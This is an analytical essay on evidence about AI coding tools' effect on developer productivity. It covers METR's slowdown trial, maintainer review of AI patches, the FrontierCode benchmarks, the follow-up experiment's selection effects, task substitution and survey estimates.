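The data can't support that conclusion. Those scores correspond to typical errors of about 11 percentage points for the steady rise and 10 for no change, a tiny difference with only five data points. In so small a sample, the method also penalizes a sloping line, because the line has to extrapolate when the first or last model is left out. It even scores no change as better than a jump in late 2024, although METR reports a large increase between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the author also thinks there may have been a jump.

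The reanalysis does show that METR's merge rates are compatible with no improvement during 2025. Merge rates also can't capture the kind of progress METR saw in Claude 4 Opus, where patches went from failing the tests to needing a clean-up. That progress would still save a developer time.

Readers who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected to the choice of models. The five models mix Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet with its larger Opus and stop just before Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a clear step up. One of those programmers, Simon Willison (2026), called Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 an inflection point that had opened up much harder coding problems. The blog's author accepted that such a step might have happened, but noted that people had said the same throughout 2025 and that nobody had measured merge rates for the newer models as carefully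 as METR had for the earlier ones.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* includes a response from Joel Becker, who worked on both the trial and the maintainer review. He argues that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, going from an 8-minute horizon to a 50-minute one takes about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months at that pace. This holds only if the horizon based on maintainers' verdicts grows as fast as the one based on tests, and METR's data are far too noisy to show whether it does. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two doubling times is about 160 months wide.

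### Why about half passed here and none in August 2025

The most obvious difference is size. The human-written versions averaged about 17 changed lines here and over 500 in August. A longer change has more places for errors, and most of the August changes also needed documentation, which short bug fixes often don't.

The two reviews also used different rules. In the August review, a single problem made a change unmergeable. In the later review, maintainers gave an overall verdict and could overlook a small flaw. They had no style checker to point out such flaws, and they ignored missing tests. Ignoring missing tests wouldn't have made the August changes mergeable, since each had at least two other problems, but a maintainer might have overlooked some of those.

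Chance could also have played a part. If maintainers accept 40 percent of passing patches, they will reject four in a row about one time in eight.

The later review therefore lowers the estimate of how much rework explains. For the developer with 100 one-hour issues and a model that solves 50 of them, the total is about 67 hours if all 50 solutions need 20 minutes of fixes, as the August review suggested. It is 57 hours if 29 are mergeable as they stand and only the other 21 need those fixes, or 71 if the developer discards the 21 and starts again. Rework then accounts for between a tenth and a third of the gap between 50 hours and 119. Some of that loss overlaps with the loss from weak tests, because the maintainers' rejections include wrong fixes that better tests would have caught.

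These figures suit short bug fixes. The trial's issues were larger, and the August rate may be nearer the truth for them.

### Measurements with 2026 models

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest successor to METR's review, a benchmark that uses written criteria instead of live reviewers. It comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and specified what a change must do for them to merge it. A solution that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. Tests and other automatic checks cover most of what a program can verify, while a language model judges qualities like readability. Tests that the models write also count, and must fail on the original code to show that they detect the problem.

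In one task, the model must create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so the patch would pass a behavioural test. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would move. The maintainer had classed this as a problem that would block a merge.

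When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks and more blockers:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 points |
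| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 points |

These scores aren't merge rates. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition separately reports the share of solutions that clear every blocker. That share must be at least as high as the score, because a solution that clears the blockers can still lose marks for lesser faults. The scores also can't show whether merge rates are rising, because Cognition changed the benchmark between versions.

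They do suggest that strong 2026 models still often fall short of what maintainers ask for, though harder tasks explain some of the difference from SWE-bench Verified, where scores passed 80 percent. *SWE-Gate* (2026) tests separately whether a repair works and whether it meets requirements taken from maintainers' reviews, such as compatibility. Many of the repairs that worked did not meet those requirements.

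Davis (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 real pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, all meant to make software faster and collected up to June 2026. Maintainers merged 54.4 percent of the agents' pull requests and 73.3 percent of the people's. Dividing the agents' rate by the people's, as METR does with its golden patches, gives 74 percent.

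That is higher than METR's 58 percent for passing patches, but real merge rates are a poor measure of code quality. The person running an agent can discard bad attempts before submitting and respond to feedback afterward. Projects also close pull requests for reasons unrelated to quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) traced only 35.7 percent of rejections to a clear failure by the agent, and found no visible reason for another 33.1 percent. Of the merged pull requests, 15.4 percent had needed a reviewer's feedback or direct edits.

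Approval doesn't guarantee that a change works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 merged fixes by agents for slow software and found that nine gave no significant improvement or made performance worse. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of one needing a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. The same agent supplied about 70 percent of those fixes, so a later fix may take a developer less time than writing it by hand.

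## Why experts gained so little on code they knew

The time AI saves depends on the quality of its code and on how quickly the developer would have finished without it. The developers in METR's trial were unusually quick because they had worked on their projects for years. That familiarity is one of the better-supported reasons AI helped them so little, but it can't fully explain why they became slower, since a developer who knows the code well can ignore the AI.

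### Twenty possible causes

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown, grouped them by how they would work, and judged how well the evidence supported each one:

| | Likely to contribute | Unclear | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes developers' time directly | Over-optimism about AI | Trading speed for ease; weaker first drafts of pull requests | |
| Makes developers faster without AI | Familiarity with the repository; unwritten project knowledge | | |
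| Makes AI less useful | Large, complex repositories; unreliable AI output | Poor skill with AI tools; waiting for output; weak AI setup | Outdated models |
| Artifact of the experiment | | Overuse of AI; unrepresentative tasks; larger scope with AI; order of issues | Unfamiliar editor; cheating or underuse of AI; dropped issues; choice of time measure; choice of estimator |

Nine of the 20 possible causes are artifacts, which are features of the experiment that distort its result. The researchers didn't find good evidence for any of the nine, though they left four open. Unwritten project knowledge could also go in the third row, because the AI doesn't have it.

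Some of the evidence comes from 128 screen recordings, 143 hours in total. METR had people label what the developer was doing in steps of about 10 seconds, using 27 labels that included reading code, running tests and writing a prompt. METR then dropped recordings that were broken, showed cheating or differed from the developer's reported time by more than 20 percent. That left 74, of which 44 were for issues where AI was allowed.

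METR also collected the developers' working notes, surveyed and interviewed them at the end, and sorted their comments by theme. The researchers often asked pointed questions about their own early hypotheses, and they accept that this may have biased some answers.

Finally, they compared subgroups of issues by adding two terms to the main regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta_1 \text{AI}_i + \beta_2 X_i + \beta_3 (\text{AI}_i \times X_i) + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

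Here $X_i$ is 1 if the issue has some characteristic, such as having a developer who had used Cursor before, and 0 otherwise. The change in completion time is $e^{\beta_1} - 1$ for issues without the characteristic and $e^{\beta_1+\beta_3} - 1$ for issues with it.

Becker and colleagues call the whole analysis speculative and suggestive, mainly because the subgroups are small. If a characteristic splits the 246 issues in half, the standard error of $\beta_3$ is about twice that of the main estimate, or 0.16. For the difference between the halves to be statistically significant, AI's effect would have to differ by a factor of about 1.36, for example no effect on one half and a 36 percent slowdown on the other. Checking many characteristics also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

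METR also didn't randomize any of these characteristics. Issues that a developer finds familiar may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways, and several of the causes overlap, so nobody can tell from the trial how much of the 19 percent slowdown each one caused.

### Where the time went

With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 percent waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often. One developer went on Twitter while waiting, and another never waited more than about 20 seconds.

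These shares give a rough idea of what caused the extra time. Suppose an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing, cleaning up and waiting take 13 percent of the 119 minutes, or about 15. The other 104 minutes are still slightly more than the original 100. So prompting and extra idling must have used up all the time that AI saved on coding and searching, and a little more. This assumes that the recordings are typical of the trial, which they may not be, because METR labelled the shorter ones first and many developers didn't record small changes after review.

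The developers rejected most of the code they prompted the AI for, accepting fewer than 44 percent of its generations in Cursor. If each attempt has the same chance of being accepted, getting one acceptable result takes at least 2.3 attempts on average. After rejecting a generation, developers either tried another prompt or gave up and undid the changes. One developer "wasted at least an hour" on an issue this way before solving it by hand.

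Developers also had to work on the AI-generated code they accepted. Three quarters said they read every line, all said they had to modify it, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes.

The developers believed throughout that AI was saving them time, which is why Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown. Of those causes, only over-optimism explains why people would keep using a tool that made them slower, since developers who noticed the lost time would presumably have used AI less.

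### Familiar tasks and unwritten knowledge

Before METR randomized each issue, the developer rated their experience with that type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). AI slowed developers down more on issues they rated 4 or 5. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. That seems generous, because they have ratings for only the later half of the issues, so the difference would need to be a factor of about 1.55 to be statistically significant.

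The developers also rated how much documentation or other reference material they would need. According to the paper, AI slowed them down more when they needed less. However, the paper describes the scale inconsistently. A rating of 3 means the developer could work entirely from memory, yet ratings of 2 or lower are described as needing little reference material. This is probably a writing error, but if the analysis used the same rule, the result would be that AI slowed developers down more when they needed more reference material.

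The developers' comments fit the familiarity explanation, though the ratings can't prove it. One developer had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a set of changes, and estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Cursor showed another a helper function in their own project that they had never seen. But one developer said of the specialized code they maintain that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

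In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk to software engineers, Becker (2025) says that an expert may already know the solution and only have to type it, so explaining the task to an AI adds a step. Familiarity with the code speeds up the work much more than it speeds up prompting and checking. For example, an issue might take a newcomer 81 minutes and a maintainer five. If prompting an AI and checking its work takes 15 minutes, the newcomer saves over an hour and the maintainer loses 10 minutes.

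Unwritten knowledge also affects the quality of the AI's work. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong part of the code. Another gave the example of a line that looks unnecessary but has to stay for backwards compatibility in an odd case. The developers knew what data the code would have to handle, but it was hard to put all of that in a prompt.

If familiarity and large codebases are the main reasons AI didn't help, AI should help much more on new projects. METR tried to test this with a hackathon where a random half of the teams could use AI. In *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, Becker (2025) recalls that judges scored those teams only about four percentile points higher. METR never published the experiment, and Becker warns that the estimate was extremely noisy and might contain mistakes, so it's weak evidence either way.

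### Two participants' experiences

Domenic Denicola is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. Denicola had almost no experience with coding agents before the trial and worked mostly in Cursor's agent mode.

The agent was bad at matching the project's style. When Denicola asked it for large numbers of tests, it ignored the examples in neighbouring folders, left out links to the bugs, and tested things it had made up instead of what users had reported. Denicola kept improving the prompt until the agent could write three or four good tests in a row, but it would eventually go wrong again, and Denicola would have to start a new session with the same prompt. One batch of tests took 4 hours and 20 minutes, against a forecast of one hour.

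The models also struggled with web specifications, the documents that define how browsers must behave. They tended to write code from memory of older versions instead of following the current text. Google's Gemini kept adding a constant that isn't in the specification, even after being told it was wrong. A lack of unwritten knowledge doesn't explain this error, since the specification is public.

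On issues without AI, Denicola just wrote the code. The tasks were small, and the project was familiar. Working with AI had felt faster, but looking back, Denicola didn't find the slowdown surprising. Getting the agent to do repetitive work had been more like a game, and more fun than writing the same thing over and over.

The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that AI cut Quentin Anthony's completion time by 38 percent, making Anthony one of four developers who were faster with it. Anthony thinks developers treat language models "more like a magic bullet" than a tool, and doesn't attribute the others' slowdown to a lack of skill. In an interview with DX, a company that measures developer productivity, Anthony argues for using AI selectively, on tasks it handles well. The interview also covers how to use the idle time while a model works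 and how to deal with "context rot", where a model's answers get worse as a conversation gets longer. Denicola's failing sessions may have been an example of context rot.

Anthony's advice may be good, but the trial can't show that it caused the speedup. Developers in the trial had 15 issues on average. For a developer with that many, the noise in the data implies a standard error of about 0.32 on the log scale, so a measured time saving of 38 percent would have a 95 percent interval from a 67 percent saving to a 16 percent increase. Another participant, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, got a personal estimate from METR that ranged from a 200 percent slowdown to a 40 percent speedup.

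If AI had slowed all 16 developers by exactly 19 percent, we would expect four or five of them to look faster by chance, and four did. The developers may well have differed in how much AI helped them, but the number who looked faster isn't evidence that they did.

### Converting an hour's horizon into a maintainer's time

If familiarity matters this much, the length of a task depends on who does it. A one-hour time horizon refers to an hour's work by someone who is new to the code. To express it in a maintainer's time, we divide by the ratio $r$ between the newcomer's time and the maintainer's:

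$$h_{\text{maintainer}} = \frac{h}{r}$$

Kwa and colleagues measured this ratio on METR's own issues. They define context as what experienced employees know that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts, such as which past bugs resemble a new one. They have times from both maintainers and outside contractors for four tasks:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score (out of 1) |
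|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a chart-drawing step that crashes | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12, so a one-hour horizon is equivalent to about 5 minutes of a maintainer's time, or 3 to 12 minutes across the range of ratios.

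This conversion could explain much of why experts gained so little. It lowers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predicted success rate on two-hour issues from 32 percent to between 4 and 11 percent. In the example of a developer with 100 one-hour issues, the model would solve only 7 to 18 of them, and the developer's total time would rise from about 50 hours to between 82 and 93.

But four tasks is a small sample, and three of them took the maintainer only five minutes. On tasks that short, the contractors could have spent much of their time getting the project running, which a person only has to do once. The ratio may therefore be smaller for longer issues. The one 20-minute task had the lowest ratio, but the contractor who did it scored only 0.25 and would have needed longer to finish it properly.

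The later agent test by METR provides a check, because the agent's 38 percent pass rate was close to what the curve predicts with no conversion at all. The ratio that best fits this result is 1.1, and even the bottom of the 95 percent interval for the agent's success rate implies a ratio of only 3.5. A ratio of 5 or more doesn't fit. (A footnote in METR's update says that measuring length in maintainers' time should make these issues easier than benchmark tasks of the same length. This appears to be backwards, since the same issues would take a newcomer longer.)

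The mismatch may exist partly because outsiders lose less time on well-documented projects. METR read all 18 issues and concluded that none required private knowledge, because both projects discuss their work in public.

The grading also differed, since maintainers graded the models' work on METR's own issues by hand, while the 38 percent comes from automatic tests. If the agent had a 41 percent chance of producing a mergeable change, as the unconverted horizon predicts, METR would find none in 15 less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the chance were 5 to 15 percent, as the converted horizon predicts, METR would find none 9 to 46 percent of the time. So the converted horizon fits the holistic scores, and the unconverted one fits the test scores. Some of the apparent effect of context in METR's first experiment may therefore come from stricter grading.

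Models and newcomers also have trouble with different things. Kwa and colleagues saw contractors get stuck on unfamiliar tools and statistical methods, which the models generally knew about, but the models struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. None of the three models completed the comment-writing task in about 30 attempts. A contractor's time is therefore only a rough guide to how hard an issue is for a model.

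For code that only has to pass tests, a ratio between 1.1 and 3.5 is more realistic. The developer with 100 issues would then need between 56 and 77 hours, so whose hours are counted explains up to about two fifths of the gap between 50 and 119 hours. If some of the ratio comes from stricter grading, the higher figure already includes part of the time needed to make code mergeable.

### Reliability, lost context and a weaker setup

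Becker offers further reasons why a model could do well on benchmarks and still save developers little time. One is that a developer can only stop checking the AI's work once it is right 95 to 99 percent of the time. Becker proposed this range and didn't measure it, but a simple calculation makes it plausible. If checking takes $c$ minutes and an undetected mistake later costs $L$ minutes, skipping the check saves time only when the model's success rate $p$ satisfies

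$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a check takes five minutes, the threshold is 95 percent when a mistake wastes 100 minutes and 99 percent when it wastes a little over eight hours. Either loss is plausible in a project that many other people depend on.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far from this level on all but very short tasks. Extending its success curve gives a 95 percent horizon of about a minute and a half and a 99 percent horizon of about 14 seconds. Kwa and colleagues caution that their data can't support confident estimates at such high success rates, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Even so, the figures suggest that developers were right to check nearly everything.

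Even so, checking AI output can't fully explain the slowdown. If the developers had spent no time reviewing and cleaning up that output, and nothing else had changed, they would still have been about 8 percent slower, instead of 19 percent. A perfectly reliable AI would have saved them more time, because they would also have avoided the failed prompts.

Becker's second explanation is that developers need to remember how they did one step in order to do the next. If the AI can do part A of a job quickly but can't do part B, and B depends on how A was done, the developer has to study the AI's version of A before starting B. Doing both parts without the AI may be faster. Becker believes this contributes to the gap, but nobody has measured how much time it adds. One developer in the trial said that with AI they "didn't really think about some of the problems", which could leave someone without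 the understanding they need for part B.

This drawback might not show up in the trial's estimate, because METR randomized the parts of a large job separately. If using AI on one issue left a developer less prepared for the next one, and that one was done without AI, the lost time would have counted as time spent working without AI. This would make the measured slowdown too small.

Becker also thinks the developers got less out of the models than METR does in its benchmarks, where it puts considerable effort and computing power into getting good results. Cursor used few tokens, and the developers didn't use techniques like running many attempts and having another model pick the best. Becker and colleagues point out that earlier studies found speedups with similarly few tokens, so a small token budget doesn't explain why their result differed from those studies.

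The agent test is another reason for doubt. METR used a basic scaffold there too, and the agent still passed the tests about as often as its benchmark results predicted. A better setup might have helped the developers, but the agent didn't need an elaborate one to produce working code on issues like theirs. It may have mattered more that the agent could run commands and keep testing its work, while developers used Cursor's agent on only 55 percent of AI-allowed issues.

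### Did the developers lack skill with AI tools?

Soon after METR published the trial, Willison argued that getting a large benefit from AI takes much more practice than people expect. He pointed out that most of the developers were new to Cursor, and that one of those who did best with AI had a lot of Cursor experience.

Becker and colleagues looked for a learning curve. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed issues for each developer made no clear difference. The slowdown also didn't shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. Only one developer had more than 50 hours, counting time before and during the trial, and that developer was faster with AI.

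Supporters of the practice explanation can read this as weak evidence of a J-curve, in which people lose time while they learn a tool and gain it back later. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person, and a typical developer would have about a 29 percent chance of looking faster even if AI made them 19 percent slower.

The top group's result also depends on how developers counted their hours. Becker describes a developer in the 30-to-50-hour group who had used Cursor as their main editor in 2024. Time-tracking software had logged 140 hours, but the developer gave a conservative estimate of 50. Moving this person into the top group would bring its result back toward zero. An audience member replied that the developer already in the top group might also have given a conservative estimate, and Becker agreed that the data can't rule out a J-curve.

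Comparing experienced and inexperienced users also has a further problem. Someone who has relied on AI for hundreds of hours may have become slower at working without it. Becker and colleagues note that this would look like a speedup from AI even if the person had become no better at using it.

Participants and researchers who saw the work mostly doubt that a lack of basic skill with the AI tools slowed the developers. Denicola found agent mode easy to learn and thought METR's short training was enough. Becker watched many of the recordings and saw reasonable prompting, sometimes better than Becker's own. METR also emailed developers tips when it noticed something they could easily improve, such as pointing the agent to the relevant files. It's still possible that both the developers and METR's staff lacked a more advanced skill. Denicola thinks giving detailed instructions to several agents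 at once would have worked better than watching one, but the trial didn't test that.

A lack of basic skill with AI tools is unlikely to have been the main cause of the slowdown, but there is very little evidence about what hundreds of hours of practice would do. METR's follow-up experiment, which began in August 2025, hasn't settled this. METR considers the results unreliable, and the models were improving while the developers gained experience, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

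## Repeating the trial with later tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see how AI's effect on developers changed as the tools improved. Developers finished their tasks slightly faster on average when they could use AI. But many of the developers who had the most to gain from AI did not take part, and many of the tasks where it would have helped most were left out, so METR considers the result unreliable. It has since tried several other methods, but none of them measures how long people take without AI.

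### The second experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR kept the first trial's basic design but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

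| Group | Change in completion time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second experiment include zero. If we treat them as 95 percent intervals and weight each group's estimate by its precision, the overall change is about −6 percent, with an interval of roughly −17 to +5.

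The returning developers provide better evidence that something changed. The difference between +19 and −18 percent is about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the two experiments as independent. The two groups aren't quite the same, because the +19 percent estimate includes six people who didn't come back.

If familiarity explains much of the first result, AI should help more on small, new projects. The newly recruited developers had more projects of that kind than the returning developers, but their estimated gain was smaller. The two groups' estimates differ by only about one standard error, so this is very weak evidence against the explanation.

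### How missing tasks hide a speedup

METR's main concern is selection effects, which are biases that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. An increasing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. One participant compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR (2026) thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed.

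In METR's surveys, 30 to 50 percent of the developers who took part said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that a developer submits ten two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4 percent of the time, and withholds one task like the 20-hour one:

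| | Time by hand | Time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten submitted tasks | 20 hours | 19.2 hours | −4% |
| One withheld task | 20 hours | 2 hours | −90% |
| All eleven tasks | 40 hours | 21.2 hours | −47% |

The experiment would measure a 4 percent saving for someone whose total working time AI had nearly halved. Only one task in eleven is missing, but it accounts for half of the hours. In general, if withheld tasks make up a share $w$ of the time that all the work would take by hand, then

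$$S_{\text{all}} = (1-w)\,S_{\text{submitted}} + w\,S_{\text{withheld}}$$

With less extreme numbers, the bias is small. If the withheld tasks made up a tenth of the hours and AI halved the time they took, the true change would be −9 percent instead of −4. METR believes selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. The 30 to 50 percent figure is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, so the share of missing work could be much lower.

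Even if the developer had submitted the long task, the regression METR used in the first trial would have shown a change of only about −22 percent, because it averages proportional changes and gives a 20-hour task no more weight than a two-hour one.

The example also assumes that the developer correctly estimated how much time AI would save. In the first trial, developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. AI might have helped less than people expected on some of the tasks they withheld.

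### Unfinished tasks and overlapping work

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks, which left no times without AI for comparison. If developers mostly abandon the long tasks, the average time without AI comes out too short, and AI looks less helpful than it is. In the first trial, developers left about the same number of tasks unfinished with and without AI.

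Coding agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took, because developers often switched to unrelated work while an agent ran. Suppose a developer spends five minutes writing a prompt, does other work for 35 minutes while the agent runs, and spends five minutes reviewing its output. The developer could record either 10 minutes or 45. If the task would have taken 45 minutes by hand, the measured time saving would be 78 percent using the first figure and zero using the second.

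Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. METR considered this problem and the timing problem less severe than the selection effects.

METR concludes that the results probably understate how much AI helped these developers, which seems likely because missing people, withheld tasks and abandoned tasks all tend to hide a speedup. But the measured speedup isn't a guaranteed lower bound, since developers who left out the agent's running time could have made AI look faster than it was, at least if they would otherwise have sat and waited. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this partly on conversations with participants and calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

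### Variation between tasks and developers

If the missing tasks resembled the ones where AI helped most, variation within METR's published data could give some idea of how much is missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for that variation, first estimating an overall speedup of 6 percent, which matches the combined estimate above.

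TFD then separated the tasks where the developer had forecast, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour. The speedup was 12 percent on those tasks and 5 percent on the rest. Developers' forecasts therefore helped identify the tasks where AI gave a larger speedup, but even on those tasks the measured gain was modest.

TFD compared developers using a mixed-effects model, which estimates an effect for each person while pulling extreme estimates toward the average. The largest individual speedup was 25 percent. This adjustment makes sense when each developer has few tasks, but it can understate the speedup of someone who really did benefit much more than the others.

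TFD used these figures for a rough correction that assumes half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing. To estimate the speedup on the missing tasks, TFD added the 7-point difference between the two kinds of task to the overall speedup of 6 or 7 percent. Averaging that estimate with the overall speedup gives about 10 percent. For the missing developers, the same calculation starts from the most sped-up developer's 25 percent and gives about 28 percent. The average of the two results is roughly 20 percent.

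TFD deliberately chose values that favoured a large speedup and doesn't present 20 percent as a best guess. It also chose the one-hour cutoff partly because that produced a bigger difference between tasks, and it doesn't estimate uncertainty. Even so, the correction can't set an upper limit on the speedup, because the withheld tasks may be unlike anything in the data. Someone who withholds a task because it would take 18 extra hours by hand expects a far larger gain than participants typically forecast for the tasks they submitted.

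### Time saved on work that wouldn't have been done

A different problem could make AI look more useful than it is. When AI makes some kinds of task quicker, people do more of them, including tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For the tasks they would have skipped, comparing the time taken with AI to the time needed by hand overstates the benefit, because nobody would have done them by hand.

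METR (2026) illustrates this task substitution with an engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and so writes four documents and eight pull requests.

There are two ways to calculate the speedup. The old mix of four documents and four pull requests used to take eight hours and now takes six, so the engineer is 33 percent faster. The new mix would have taken 12 hours without AI and takes eight with it, so the engineer is 50 percent faster. In symbols, with $t$ for the time per task, $x$ for the number of tasks, and 0 and 1 for before and after AI:

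$$\text{old-mix ratio} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j}, \qquad \text{new-mix ratio} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

The gain in value normally lies between the two. The old mix leaves out the benefit of moving time toward work that has become cheaper, while the new mix treats that work as though it had always been worth its old cost. METR's example measures value as the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so that the engineer needs some of both. The table also includes METR's more extreme example, in which a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one:

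| | AI makes pull requests 2 times faster | AI makes pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on the old mix | +33% | +67% |
| Gain in value | +41% | +124% |
| Speedup on the new mix | +50% | +200% |

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the ordering and show that the new-mix figure can exceed the gain in value by any amount. The gap is largest for what they call "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of them started building personal apps with Claude Code when the model became able to produce a working app in a single attempt. Each app would previously have taken months, but the author had never thought the apps worth that much time, so the gain in value was modest.

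The proof assumes that people divide their time in the most valuable way and know how much AI speeds up each task. The developers in the first trial didn't know this. METR accepts that mistaken beliefs could reverse the ordering in practice, for example if people shifted time to tasks where AI only seemed to help.

Task substitution also affects how to count the withheld 20-hour task. If the developer would have done it without AI, then AI saved 18 hours. If the developer would have skipped it, the task was worth less than 20 hours of work, and the 47 percent saving overstates the benefit. The tasks developers were most reluctant to do by hand may often be ones they wouldn't have attempted before AI. So the true gain in value could be higher than the experiment's estimate but still well below the savings developers report.

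### Estimates from coding-agent transcripts

Researchers who study records of ordinary work don't have to persuade anyone to give up AI. Amy Deng of METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. Deng used GPT-5 to estimate, from a condensed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work without AI. Deng then divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every 10-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

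The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven people. Deng treats these as a soft upper limit on how much more productive AI made them. In the 34 cases Deng could compare, the model's time estimates tended to be longer than people's and were typically off by a factor of two or three. Staff who estimated their own savings for a few days all gave lower figures than the transcript-based estimates. The 10-minute windows may also miss time, because someone who types one prompt and then reads the output for half an hour is recorded as working for 10 minutes.

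Some of the work probably wouldn't have been done without AI. One staff member said this was true of 3.5 of eight pull requests, which made up about 47 percent of the estimated time to do all eight by hand.

The transcripts also leave out work that people did without Claude Code. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, four times as fast as without AI, and four hours in meetings. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a 2.5-fold gain. But that gain applies to the new mix of work, in which coding makes up 16 of the 20 hours. If the researcher used to spend four hours a day coding and four in meetings, AI would cut that old day to five hours, a gain of only 1.6-fold.

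The person with the 13-fold saving averaged more than two main agents at once, while everyone else averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng suggests that METR's experiments may underestimate how much AI helps because they have people work on one task at a time. This is plausible, but the extra tasks given to parallel agents may be less valuable, and with only seven people, the effect of parallel agents can't be separated from other differences in how they work.

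Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex. It looked for days on which one person's merged work would have taken more than 24 hours by hand, by the median estimate of three models. The share of such days rose from 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent a year later. This is good evidence that some developers were producing more code per day. But Epoch AI also treats the result only as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

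### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked the value question in three versions, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents therefore seem to recognize that a large time saving doesn't produce an equally large gain in value.

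On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speed ratio of 1.25 that developers in the first trial thought they had achieved. Their measured ratio was 0.84, so they had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated theirs by the same factor, the median of 3 would fall to 2, but nobody has checked whether people got better or worse at judging AI over the following year.

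METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier overestimates and corrected for them, but they could also have overcorrected or had less suitable work. METR also looked closely at seven people who had answered 10 times or more on at least two value questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

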